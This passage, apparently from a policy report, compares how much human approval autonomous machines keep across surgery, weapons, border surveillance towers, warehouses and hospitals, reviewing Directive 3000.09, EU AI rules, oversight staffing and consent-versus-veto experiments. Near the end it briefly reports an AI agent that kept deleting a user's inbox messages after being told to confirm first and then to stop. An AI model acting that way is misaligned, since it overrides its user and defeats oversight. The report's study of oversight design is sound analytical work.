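| 4. High autonomy | Operates with minimal human intervention | 0 |
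| 5. Full autonomy | Operates with no human involvement | 0 |

The widely used da Vinci robot is at level 1. Of the three robots at level 3, one cuts bone for knee and hip implants, one guides needles for prostate biopsies and one harvests hair for transplants. For the bone-cutting robot, TSolution One, software designs a plan from the patient's anatomy. The surgeon is in the loop for the plan, then on the loop while the robot cuts, watching the tool and a monitor.

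Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, partly because new level 2 robots have appeared since 2017, but their counts support this only weakly. Level 1 robots made up 12 of the 15 robots that the FDA first cleared before 2015 (80%) and 30 of the 34 first cleared since then (88%). The only new robot at level 3 dates from 2015. The numbers are small and cover models rather than operations, so one popular model could change practice without changing the percentages much.

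This seems to be the latest count. The January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still uses the figures of 86% and 6%. But *Surgery 4.0* (2026) argues that high autonomy is already routine in some specialties. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

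The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone cutting at level 4 because the robot removes tissue by itself, while Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. Their survey also covered only robots that met its definition, which may have excluded eye lasers. Whichever level is used, the surgeon approves a plan and then watches a machine carry it out.

Approving a whole plan may be a better check than approving each movement. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, reject plans far more often than individual requests. But a good plan does not help if the robot's map of the bone is slightly out of place, so the surgeon must also be able to notice an error and stop the tool in time.

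### When stopping is not safe

A warehouse robot can usually respond to a problem by stopping, but in a hospital, stopping may do harm. The robot that trapped the nurse in the lift was standing still. A stalled cart can block a bed on its way to an emergency operation, and if a surgical robot stops halfway through a cut, someone else has to finish it. A patient under anaesthetic cannot move away or call for help, so a person has to stay close enough to take over.

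*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) looked for other obstacles by observing nurses in a large New England hospital for 53 hours. It identified 78 barriers to robots and other technology. For example, patients may refuse to cooperate, become aggressive or misuse equipment, and staff may fear legal liability. The study concludes that robots currently suit background roles best, which is consistent with delivery robots stopping short of the bedside. However, the researchers saw few robots in use, so the barriers are mostly predictions.

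Surgeons also keep the power of approval because of liability. In the level 2 and level 3 systems, the surgeon reviews the robot's proposed actions or strategy, decides what it should carry out, and is therefore responsible for the result. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate now but not for more autonomous robots. A surgeon might give only nominal approval, signing a plan and taking the blame for it without being able to tell how the software reached it.

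Device approval also slows change. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 robots through a route that requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which favours small changes. A level 4 or 5 robot might instead need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which costs more and takes longer. Regulators might also decide that such a robot was practising medicine, which is more the concern of medical societies than of the FDA. A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the final decision to the surgeon.

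Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs only a little from the last, until a much more complex machine reaches the market without a matching increase in evidence. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical test data, although all three at level 3 did. Predicate creep resembles drift, except that a regulator reviews every step. Because each review compares the new robot with an earlier one, regulators may never assess the total change since the first.

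## Which rules govern a change of operating mode?

A rule can regulate the machine, for instance by requiring a stop button, or the human role, by requiring a trained guard at the screen. It can also regulate the change itself, by requiring a review before a robot that used to wait for human approval starts to act without it. Rules that regulate the change are rare. The US law that ties funding for border towers to autonomy regulates only the machine. The industrial robot standards regulate who may switch modes, but not whether a person must approve the robot's next action.

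### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule for armed systems is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it, and the directive then calls it "operator-supervised", which corresponds to a human on the loop.

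Both kinds must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each shot, though readers often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the 2012 version by a Washington research organisation, points out that the directive has no such requirement and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A commander can exercise judgment hours before a shot, by deciding where to put a gun, what it may fire at and when to switch it on. The directive also sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, so it does not ban them.

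Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying this wording over from 2012 without making it clearer. Loose wording may be justified, since one phrase has to cover both a ship's gun with two seconds to stop a missile and a sentry gun with ten minutes to watch someone walk up. But it also makes it hard to show that a unit has broken the rule. If "appropriate" can mean one decision per shot or one per month, a unit that switches from the first to the second may comply with the rule throughout.

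The directive is more specific about who must approve a weapon. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the operators' training and controls allow for human judgment and that the weapon stops or requests more input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

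### Guarding a base against drones

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have no intended autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. These weapons can be located away from the site they defend. Similar exemptions cover the defence of ships and vehicles, crewed or uncrewed, and non-lethal measures such as jamming when the target is equipment.

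Bullfrog, the Marine Corps' anti-drone gun, shows how the exemptions work. At present an operator must approve firing. Suppose the maker adds a mode in which the gun fires at drones unless the operator stops it. The operator would move from in the loop to on the loop, but the new mode would need no senior review if the gun were defending a staffed base against fast or massed attacks. A commander who wanted to use the same mode against people approaching the fence would need that review. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without senior approval.

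The exemption makes sense because a drone leaves little time for a decision. But it depends on supervision, which is weakest in the attacks the exemption was written for. A drone detected a kilometre away and flying at 20 metres a second reaches the gun in 50 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to judge each target could check five drones in that time. If twenty came at once, the gun would engage most of them without the operator having checked them. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one *designed* to let operators stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and a gun could meet that definition even if its operator was too busy to stop it.

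Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the same exemption when it defends a base against missiles, although Patriot shot down two allied aircraft during this kind of defence in 2003. Exempt weapons still need legal review, realistic testing and a written record of why the exemption applies. These checks could catch a software fault but could miss a change in the crews' job, as Patriot's evaluators did.

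One passage on testing directly addresses changes of mode. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's test office can require further tests of each new or revised "operating state", and perhaps of the whole weapon if engineers change which states it can move between. This would cover a gun that gained an automatic mode. But the tests are meant to show how the weapon behaves in its new state, and they may not show whether one operator can keep up with it.

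### The president, the Senate and the directive

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also contained some safeguards, including one against relying too heavily on contractors. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, required it to review the directive every year after that.

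The 90 days ended in early September. Press reports on the Pentagon's drone memos in November and December mention no new version, which is weak evidence that the 2023 text is still in force. Its requirements could change quickly in any case.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the requirements into law, where a new memorandum could not remove them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the existing review process into statute. It would also spell out part of what human judgment requires:

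- operators must be able to supervise the system, and to intervene or end an engagement;
- a fail-safe must allow manual control;
- the people in control must receive enough monitoring data;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could matter more than the wording on judgment, because the gradual changes that Rasmussen and Vaughan described usually show up in near misses long before anyone dies. But a repository works only if units report honestly, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office that the draft relies on to check these weapons by two-thirds.

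The draft is less strict than reports suggest. The committee wants a person involved, but it leaves the choice between approving and monitoring to the military, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill as barring lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase, and a supervisor with a stop button would seem to meet that requirement. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law.

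### A penalty for saying no

The Pentagon has made it harder for its reviewers to hold up counter-drone weapons. A task force spokesperson said the group would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

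The memo addresses a serious problem, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and slow approval can leave a base undefended. But a reviewer who refuses a request must now explain why, and Vincent doesn't describe any similar requirement to record the risks of approving one. The reviewer is in a similar position to the depot guard whose employer counts refusals against him. The review before fielding could also become nominal approval, even though no one has abolished it.

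A larger reorganisation will add to the pressure for speed. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November calls for the command to be partly operational by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the secretary can delegate authority he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. These plans do not change who approves a shot, but they leave less time to ask how many machines each operator will supervise.

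### The UN talks

International law does not yet set a firmer limit. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons in armed conflict, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement.

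They failed, because the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

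Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, both phrases were gone. Løvold's newsletter belongs to an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the outcome. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

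The experts can start from a draft discussed in March, which called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. That wording is about as flexible as the American phrase. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, notes that the experts' latest report covers human control before and during deployment, but objects that once an enemy jams a drone's radio link, only the instructions given before launch still count. Jamming therefore moves the human supervisor from on the loop to out of the loop without any decision by the weapon's owner, and a rule about what the owner may authorise would not prevent that.

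### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Civil systems face more detailed rules, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, so a European version of the American towers would probably count. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

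Article 14 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
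- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Both a guard who approves every warning and one who watches a countdown could do all of this. Article 14 therefore regulates the machine and the human role without specifying whether the human must be in the loop or on the loop. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty on automation bias looks like the weakest, since a guard can know about the bias and still lack the time or skill to check a picture.

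The Act comes closest to requiring a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. But if both see a high confidence score from the software before they look at the faces, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second check would add much less.

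This requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only if EU or national law classes two-person verification as disproportionate. The exception covers the uses in which a wrong match could lead to someone being detained. The wording leaves some doubt about whether one person must still confirm the match when a country drops the requirement for a second. The two-person rule would not apply to a tower that detects a person without identifying them.

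These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for border, biometric and similar systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. On that timetable, no border force has to comply with Article 14 yet.

### A supervisor for machines that move

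The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, governs the machine itself. It replaces a directive written when few machines drove themselves. It excludes weapons and machines built specially for the military or police, so it could cover a warehouse robot or a depot's patrol robot but not a sentry gun.

Where relevant, a mobile machine with an autonomous mode must have a "supervisory function" for that mode. This lets a supervisor receive information and alerts remotely, without watching all the time, and order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The supervisor may give these orders only while able to see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and while the machine's protective devices are working. The information must show completely and precisely what the machine is doing and warn of any danger that requires human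 intervention.

The regulation thus accepts human-on-the-loop control as normal and aims to give the supervisor the information needed to supervise. The tablet in the Danish hospital basement seems to fall short of this standard, because it showed kitchen staff where their robots were but not what the robots were doing. The supervisory function does not limit how many machines one person may watch, though, and complete information about forty robots is of little use to someone who has time to look at only ten.

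### M-25-21 and the border towers

American civilian agencies work under a memo instead of a statute. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued M-25-21 in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes 35 systems that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses for law enforcement. An agency must test each system, assess its impact, train its users, monitor it after deployment, provide suitable human oversight, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. The system must also have a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that could not meet these conditions by April 2026 was supposed to stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

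An agency's own chief AI officer grants the waivers, after finding in writing that a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must then report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. These conditions make waivers visible, but the second ground is broad. A border agency without enough staff to watch its screens could argue that extra human oversight would impede its operations, even though the staff shortage also weakens its oversight.

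The figure of 35 counts the systems DHS placed under these rules, not those that comply. Whether DHS labels a system high-impact matters more than any waiver, because a system without the label needs neither the safeguards nor a waiver. The Just Security analysis found that DHS appears to leave the label off many tools when a person reviews their output. This seems inconsistent with M-25-21, under which a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Under DHS's apparent approach, if CBP let drones launch at a tower's alert without an agent's approval, the software would lose its reason for being exempt, and DHS would have to test it and assess its impact. But the software would stay exempt if the agent kept approving launches and stopped looking at the pictures.

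### What happens after approval?

Suppose a regulator has approved a security robot that asks a guard before it acts, with one guard for every five robots. The owner now wants to remove the approval step, give each guard twenty robots, or cut a veto window from fifteen seconds to five. The table shows what each change would trigger, assuming the rule covers the robot.

| Rule | Removing the approval step | More machines per person | A shorter veto window |
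|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, unless an exemption or an earlier approval covers the new mode | No listed trigger | Tests of the new setting, if the test office orders them |
| EU AI Act | A new assessment, if the provider had not planned the change and it affects compliance | Public bodies must update their assessment of effects on rights | The same as for removing approval |
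| EU Machinery Regulation | A new assessment, if the maker had not planned the change and it adds enough risk to need new protection | No listed trigger | The same as for removing approval |
| M-25-21 | Possibly a new high-impact label; monitoring should pick up the change | Monitoring should pick up the change | Monitoring should pick up the change |

Removing the approval step is the change most likely to lead to a review. But both EU laws exempt changes that the maker planned from the start, and the directive requires no new review for a mode that an earlier review approved. A company that sells a machine with three modes, as DODAAM did with the Super aEgis II, can have all of them assessed at once, and its customers can then switch between them without asking anyone. This is reasonable up to a point, because a crew under attack can't wait for a review each time it changes mode. But the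 original reviewers had to make assumptions about who would be monitoring the machine, and the owner may not be bound by them.

Staffing has the weakest protection. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, but it does not list the number of operators. It does require someone to monitor changes in how units use the weapon, which could include smaller crews, but it doesn't specify when such a change must go back to the senior officials. Under the AI Act, the user must follow the provider's instructions, so a limit of five robots per guard would be binding if the instructions included it, but a provider that earns more when each guard handles more robots has little reason to include one.

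A rule that applies only to changes in the machine would also not have required a review when Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

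## How do borders, warehouses and hospitals compare?

Machines now do much of the watching, carrying and steering in all these settings, but people still make most decisions to confront, search, shoot or operate on someone. The table lists border guns separately from border surveillance.

| Setting | Function that moved | Who ordered the change | Main pressure | What a person still approves | Who bears the cost of an error | Can it be undone? |
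|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border surveillance (US) | Detecting, classifying and tracking people | CBP, then Congress through its funding condition | Too few staff to watch the screens | Sending agents, stops and arrests | Mostly migrants | Yes, if CBP hires people to watch |
| Armed border guns | Watching and aiming | Armies and defence ministries | Danger to patrols (Israel), too few troops (South Korea) | Each shot, on the public evidence | People near the fence, and residents behind it | Partly: Israel sent soldiers back, then withdrew some |
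| Warehouses | Steering around people, choosing a grip | The company | Speed and labour costs | Picks the software can't plan | Workers | Yes, by putting robots back behind fences |
| Hospitals | Carrying goods, flagging visitors, cutting bone | Hospital managers and surgeons | Too few nurses, violence against staff | Orders, searches and surgical plans | Patients and staff | Yes for delivery robots, which two hospitals gave up |

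Outside surgery, the people who order the shift from approval to monitoring are rarely the ones most harmed by its mistakes. A migrant missed by one of the towers CBP buys may die of exposure, and a worker at Amazon can have a foot broken by a robot the company chose. Such mistakes also hurt CBP, which wants to catch people, and Amazon, which wants its staff at work. But both have less reason to keep an approval step than a surgeon who is liable for the plan she signs.

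Returning to manual work is easiest where the old way of working survives. MultiCare's hospitals still had nurses and pneumatic tubes when they gave up Moxi, and Israel could call up reservists. CBP would have to hire people for work in which its agents were already stretched. Agents sometimes monitored 50 to 70 camera feeds at once, a CBP official said, according to GovCIO Media, a government technology news site. An agent who divides attention evenly among 60 feeds can watch each one for one second a minute.

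If each tower sends one feed and a person can usefully watch ten, staffing CBP's 803 towers around the clock would take about 400 people, and staffing the planned 2,300 would take about 1,150. Each new tower therefore makes the change more expensive to reverse. According to GAO, the Border Patrol is still working on incentives to recruit and keep the specialists who monitor its surveillance equipment, and expects to finish in January 2027.

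### How much harm can one mistake do?

If potential harm explained the differences, the actions that could hurt someone most would still need human approval. Border guns and most surgery fit this pattern, and so do delivery robots, whose failures usually mean a late delivery. The Super aEgis II gun is the most useful case because its buyers could choose among three operating modes. According to its maker, the only source for this, they feared mistakes and kept a person in the loop.

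Missile defences and bone-cutting robots don't fit well with the pattern of humans approving each action that could do serious or irreversible harm. A wrong shot from Patriot can kill an aircrew, but the system has an automatic mode because incoming missiles leave so little time for approval. A surgeon approves a bone-cutting robot's plan but only monitors the cutting, even though the cut can't be reversed.

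Border towers raise a different problem, because agents can check the software's alerts but not what it misses. In testimony to Congress, DHS (2023) said that towers present possible threats to agents, who then decide what to do. Their review protects people from a false alert but not from a missed detection, which can be fatal in a desert. Hospital weapon scanners also leave missed detections unchecked.

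Harm therefore explains the differences better if we count only harm from the machine's actions, in cases where a person has time to refuse them. It doesn't explain who checks for harm from what the machine misses.

### Can the people exposed to it object?

The nurses who stopped trusting Moxi with blood samples probably helped end its use at their hospital, because a delivery robot has little value if staff won't give it anything to carry. A border tower works without the cooperation of the people it monitors. Warehouse workers are in between, since they can complain about a robot or press its emergency stop, but would probably risk their jobs by refusing to work near it.

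People who object to border surveillance have lost one of their main ways to complain. In March 2025 DHS shut its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and fired most of its 150 staff, which froze about 600 investigations, according to ProPublica. Two other DHS oversight offices lost nearly all their staff on the same day, according to WOLA, a human rights group. After a lawsuit, DHS said the civil rights office "continues to exist", but Government Executive (2025) reported that its layoffs were still going ahead.

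These cuts can't explain the move to autonomous towers, because CBP made the towers a regular programme in 2020, when the office was still open. The office was a weak check even before the cuts. DHS required a privacy review before an agency used certain surveillance technologies, but not a civil rights review, and the office's staff told GAO that they did not know about every technology in use.

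Coastal towers may be a better test of whether objections lead to tighter limits on surveillance. In April 2026 CBP asked the city of San Clemente, California, for permission to put an Anduril tower on a ridge overlooking most of the city, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). CBP says the tower would watch the sea. Officials told GAO that all 1,497 towers they plan to add would go to coastal and maritime areas, so more of them may overlook towns. If objections matter, CBP should accept tighter limits on coastal towers than on desert ones, such as limits on pointing cameras at homes.

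The border guns are the strongest evidence against this explanation. An intruder at the Gaza fence or near the DMZ has no say in how the gun works, yet a person apparently approves every shot. People's ability to object seems to affect whether an unpopular machine stays in use more than which of its actions need approval.

### Does an outside body inspect the machine?

The FDA can keep a surgical robot off the market, and most of the robots it has cleared move only under a surgeon's continuous control. The FAA still requires a waiver for one pilot to fly several drones at once. CBP, by contrast, decides for itself whether a tower is autonomous enough to buy, although outside validators take part in the tests.

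DHS also decides which of its own systems need extra safeguards. It does not count detection towers as "rights-impacting" AI because they only detect, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026). Civil liberties groups reply that the government could later analyse the towers' high-resolution images. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counts 51 active systems that DHS labelled high-impact. DHS excused another 46 that federal rules presume high-impact, in most cases because their output only supports a decision.

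Yet the towers receive a lot of outside scrutiny. GAO audits the programme but can only recommend changes. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) recommended that DHS's civil rights office assess surveillance technologies for bias, and DHS agreed. In June 2025 DHS asked GAO to close the recommendation because DHS had sent layoff notices to the office's staff, but GAO refused. The tower programme failed all six of GAO's privacy checks, according to *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*, an Intercept article reposted by Reader Supported News.

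An inspector's power to refuse therefore seems to matter more than the number of inspections. Even that power has a limited effect on who approves an action, since the FDA has cleared robots that cut bone while a surgeon watches. The guns again don't fit the pattern, because people approve each shot even though no regulator like the FDA licenses the weapon.

Surgery fits all three explanations, because mistakes can be grave, patients can usually refuse and a regulator can forbid it, so it can't show which matters most. The gun buyers' choice slightly supports the explanation based on harm, since they chose human approval without a regulator requiring it. But one maker's account of its customers is weak evidence for a general rule.

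### What can the public learn about failures?

A comparison of safety depends on which failures each setting has to report. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report deaths and any injury that leads to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye (*2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*). *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

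That is about three mobile robot accidents a year, which seems few for machines so common in warehouses. But the reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, which excludes those in states such as California that run their own programmes. The reports also omit most of the minor injuries that became more common in robotic warehouses, because injuries such as strained shoulders rarely require a hospital stay.

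Employers record less serious injuries in a log, with a written description of each case, according to OSHA. Injuries involving robots are difficult to find in these records. In 2019 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) said there were no standard codes for robot injuries, Claims Journal (2019) reported. Investigators in Washington state instead searched injury records for keywords, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. If an employer wrote that a "cart" had hit someone, a search for "robot" would miss the case. Near misses don't appear in these records.

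Medical devices have a broader reporting system. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report to a public database called MAUDE, while patients and health workers may report voluntarily, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a problem, including malfunctions that could injure someone, as the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025) explains. MAUDE can therefore reveal a dangerous fault before anyone is hurt.

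However, many reports arrive late. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* describes a study of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, including 2.87 million about malfunctions and 13,587 about deaths. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports late, and over two-thirds of the late ones came more than six months after they learned of the problem. Late reports were more common for devices whose faults could do more harm. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

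MAUDE also cannot show which robot is safest. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to estimate how often problems occur. A robot used in 100,000 operations could easily have more reports than a less safe one used in 1,000.

Both systems may also miss some incidents involving hospital robots. A cart that carries linen is unlikely to count as a medical device, so MAUDE would probably have no report of its faults. The public learned from journalists about the nurse whom Moxi wedged into a lift corner. She would appear in OSHA's severe injury reports only if she had been badly hurt.

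### Remains, beacons and broken cameras

Border agencies publish much about deaths and crossings but little about tower failures. In October 2024, an internal Border Patrol memo obtained by NBC revealed that roughly 150 of 500 tower cameras were not working, The Independent reported. In a letter asking DHS about the failures, members of Congress Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) said their own sources had given them different figures. Even the committee that oversees DHS could not tell from published records how many cameras worked.

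A 2019 law requires CBP to report the number and location of unidentified remains on the southwest border, and details of its rescue beacons, which people can activate to call for help. In July 2026, GAO found that CBP's 2025 report left out the number of beacons, and that no CBP report had included how often or why people used each one. Border Patrol officials said they had omitted the number by mistake and had not known that the law required the information on beacon use.

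The Border Patrol counted 5,679 people rescued in fiscal 2024 and linked 70 rescues to beacons. GAO's account of the law includes no duty to publish how many rescues began with a tower alert. Such figures may become easier to produce, because since March 2026 agents have recorded deaths and rescues in the same tool they use to log sensor activations. CBP might now also be able to check whether a sensor had detected someone who later died.

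Wider measures of border security are also incomplete. DHS must report 43 of them each year. According to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the DHS report for 2023, which reached Congress in January 2025, covered only 40, and 19 of those did not follow the legal definitions. DHS has not reassessed the statistical model behind some of its estimates of unlawful entries since developing it in 2016. Estimating how many people the towers miss would require a reliable figure for how many people cross.

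The department's AI inventory has gaps too. One immigration translation tool ran for a year before the inventory listed it as deployed, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). CBP also removed an identity-checking tool's high-impact label without giving a reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. The inventory is therefore weak evidence of which systems are in use and what safeguards they have.

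Armies disclose even less about their border guns. Outsiders learn about them mainly from manufacturers, journalists and, in Israel's case, inquiries after a disaster. A count of published failures would therefore make medical devices appear to fail far more often than sentry guns.

### Different machines, different years

The settings also differ in ways that better reporting would not fix. A missed person, a broken foot and a late blood sample can't be measured in the same unit, and a tower that watches miles of desert does a different job from a cart in a corridor. The evidence also comes from different years. The robot accident reports end in 2022, the year Amazon announced Proteus, while the main trial of South Korea's SGR-A1 gun took place in 2010 and the tower figures come from 2026. A difference between two rows of the table may therefore reflect better software rather than a different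 attitude to human control.

Many of the figures also come from companies, and outsiders can't check them. Examples are Aethon's claim that it resolves 97% of alerts without the hospital's help and DODAAM's account of its customers' settings. Companies have reason to publish their successes, while journalists and investigators tend to start looking after something has gone wrong. Because the warehouse evidence relies heavily on Amazon's own numbers and the border evidence on deaths and audits, warehouses could look better run than they are.

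A sounder comparison would use the same machine in different settings. Knightscope's robots, for example, patrol both car parks and hospitals. If both kinds of customer published how many robots each guard monitors, how quickly guards answer alerts and how often they dismiss them, readers could attribute the differences to the setting with more confidence.

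## Which design choices keep a human decision in place?

Few rules specify what a machine should do when its supervisor doesn't answer, or how many machines one person may supervise. Designers and owners decide both, and their choices determine whether a person still makes the decision on a busy night.

### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request for approval, the system can drop the action, take it, or do something harmless while it looks for someone else to ask. Suppose the depot's guard misses one request in ten. On a day with 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, a robot that treats silence as refusal leaves about ten intruders without a warning. A robot that treats silence as agreement plays about 50 needless warnings, most of them triggered by deer. Acting without an answer may be acceptable for warnings but not for police calls, so each action needs its own default.

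The robot could also pass unanswered requests to a second guard. If each guard misses one request in ten, independently of the other, only one in a hundred gets no answer. This takes some of the second guard's time, and it works less well when a storm keeps both guards busy.

Developers of AI agents mostly treat a lack of response as refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that their designs share the rule that an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Telling the agent to wait for approval is not enough to enforce this rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she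 told it to stop.

A separate program that blocks unapproved actions is more dependable. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested one for robots that share a space with people. The program blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without it every such request went ahead. But the approvals were random signals rather than human decisions, so the test doesn't show whether a person would use it well.

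### Consent or veto?

Researchers call an approval step "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, by McCarley and Wickens, summarises a 2002 experiment in which Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones that had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one. Some worked without automated help, some approved the software's proposals and some could only veto them. The software was right either 100% or 95% of the time.

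People who approved proposals destroyed the most enemy targets per missile fired, while those with a veto did about as well as those with no help. Approvers were also more likely to catch the software's false alarms and felt better informed about the situation. But participants rated approval as more work than a veto when the software was imperfect.

A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no consistent difference between consent and veto. Participants had 40 seconds to veto the software's handling of an image and 15 seconds to veto a new route, which was long enough that they often carried out the recommendation themselves before the software acted. A second experiment added shorter windows of 15 and 10 seconds. With less time, people who could only veto reported a heavier workload and did worse on both tasks. The length of the veto window may therefore matter as much as the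 choice between consent and veto.

In the twelve-operator drone experiment reported in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the version that Cummings and Mitchell considered closest to consent produced the worst scores in busy sessions. This is weak evidence against requiring approval, because that version's schedule advice distracted operators, who also had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. Operators with a veto destroyed more wrong targets than those with the two intermediate versions, but there were only eight such mistakes in the whole experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell still advise against relying on a veto where a wrong shot would have serious consequences, and consider it more suitable for reconnaissance.

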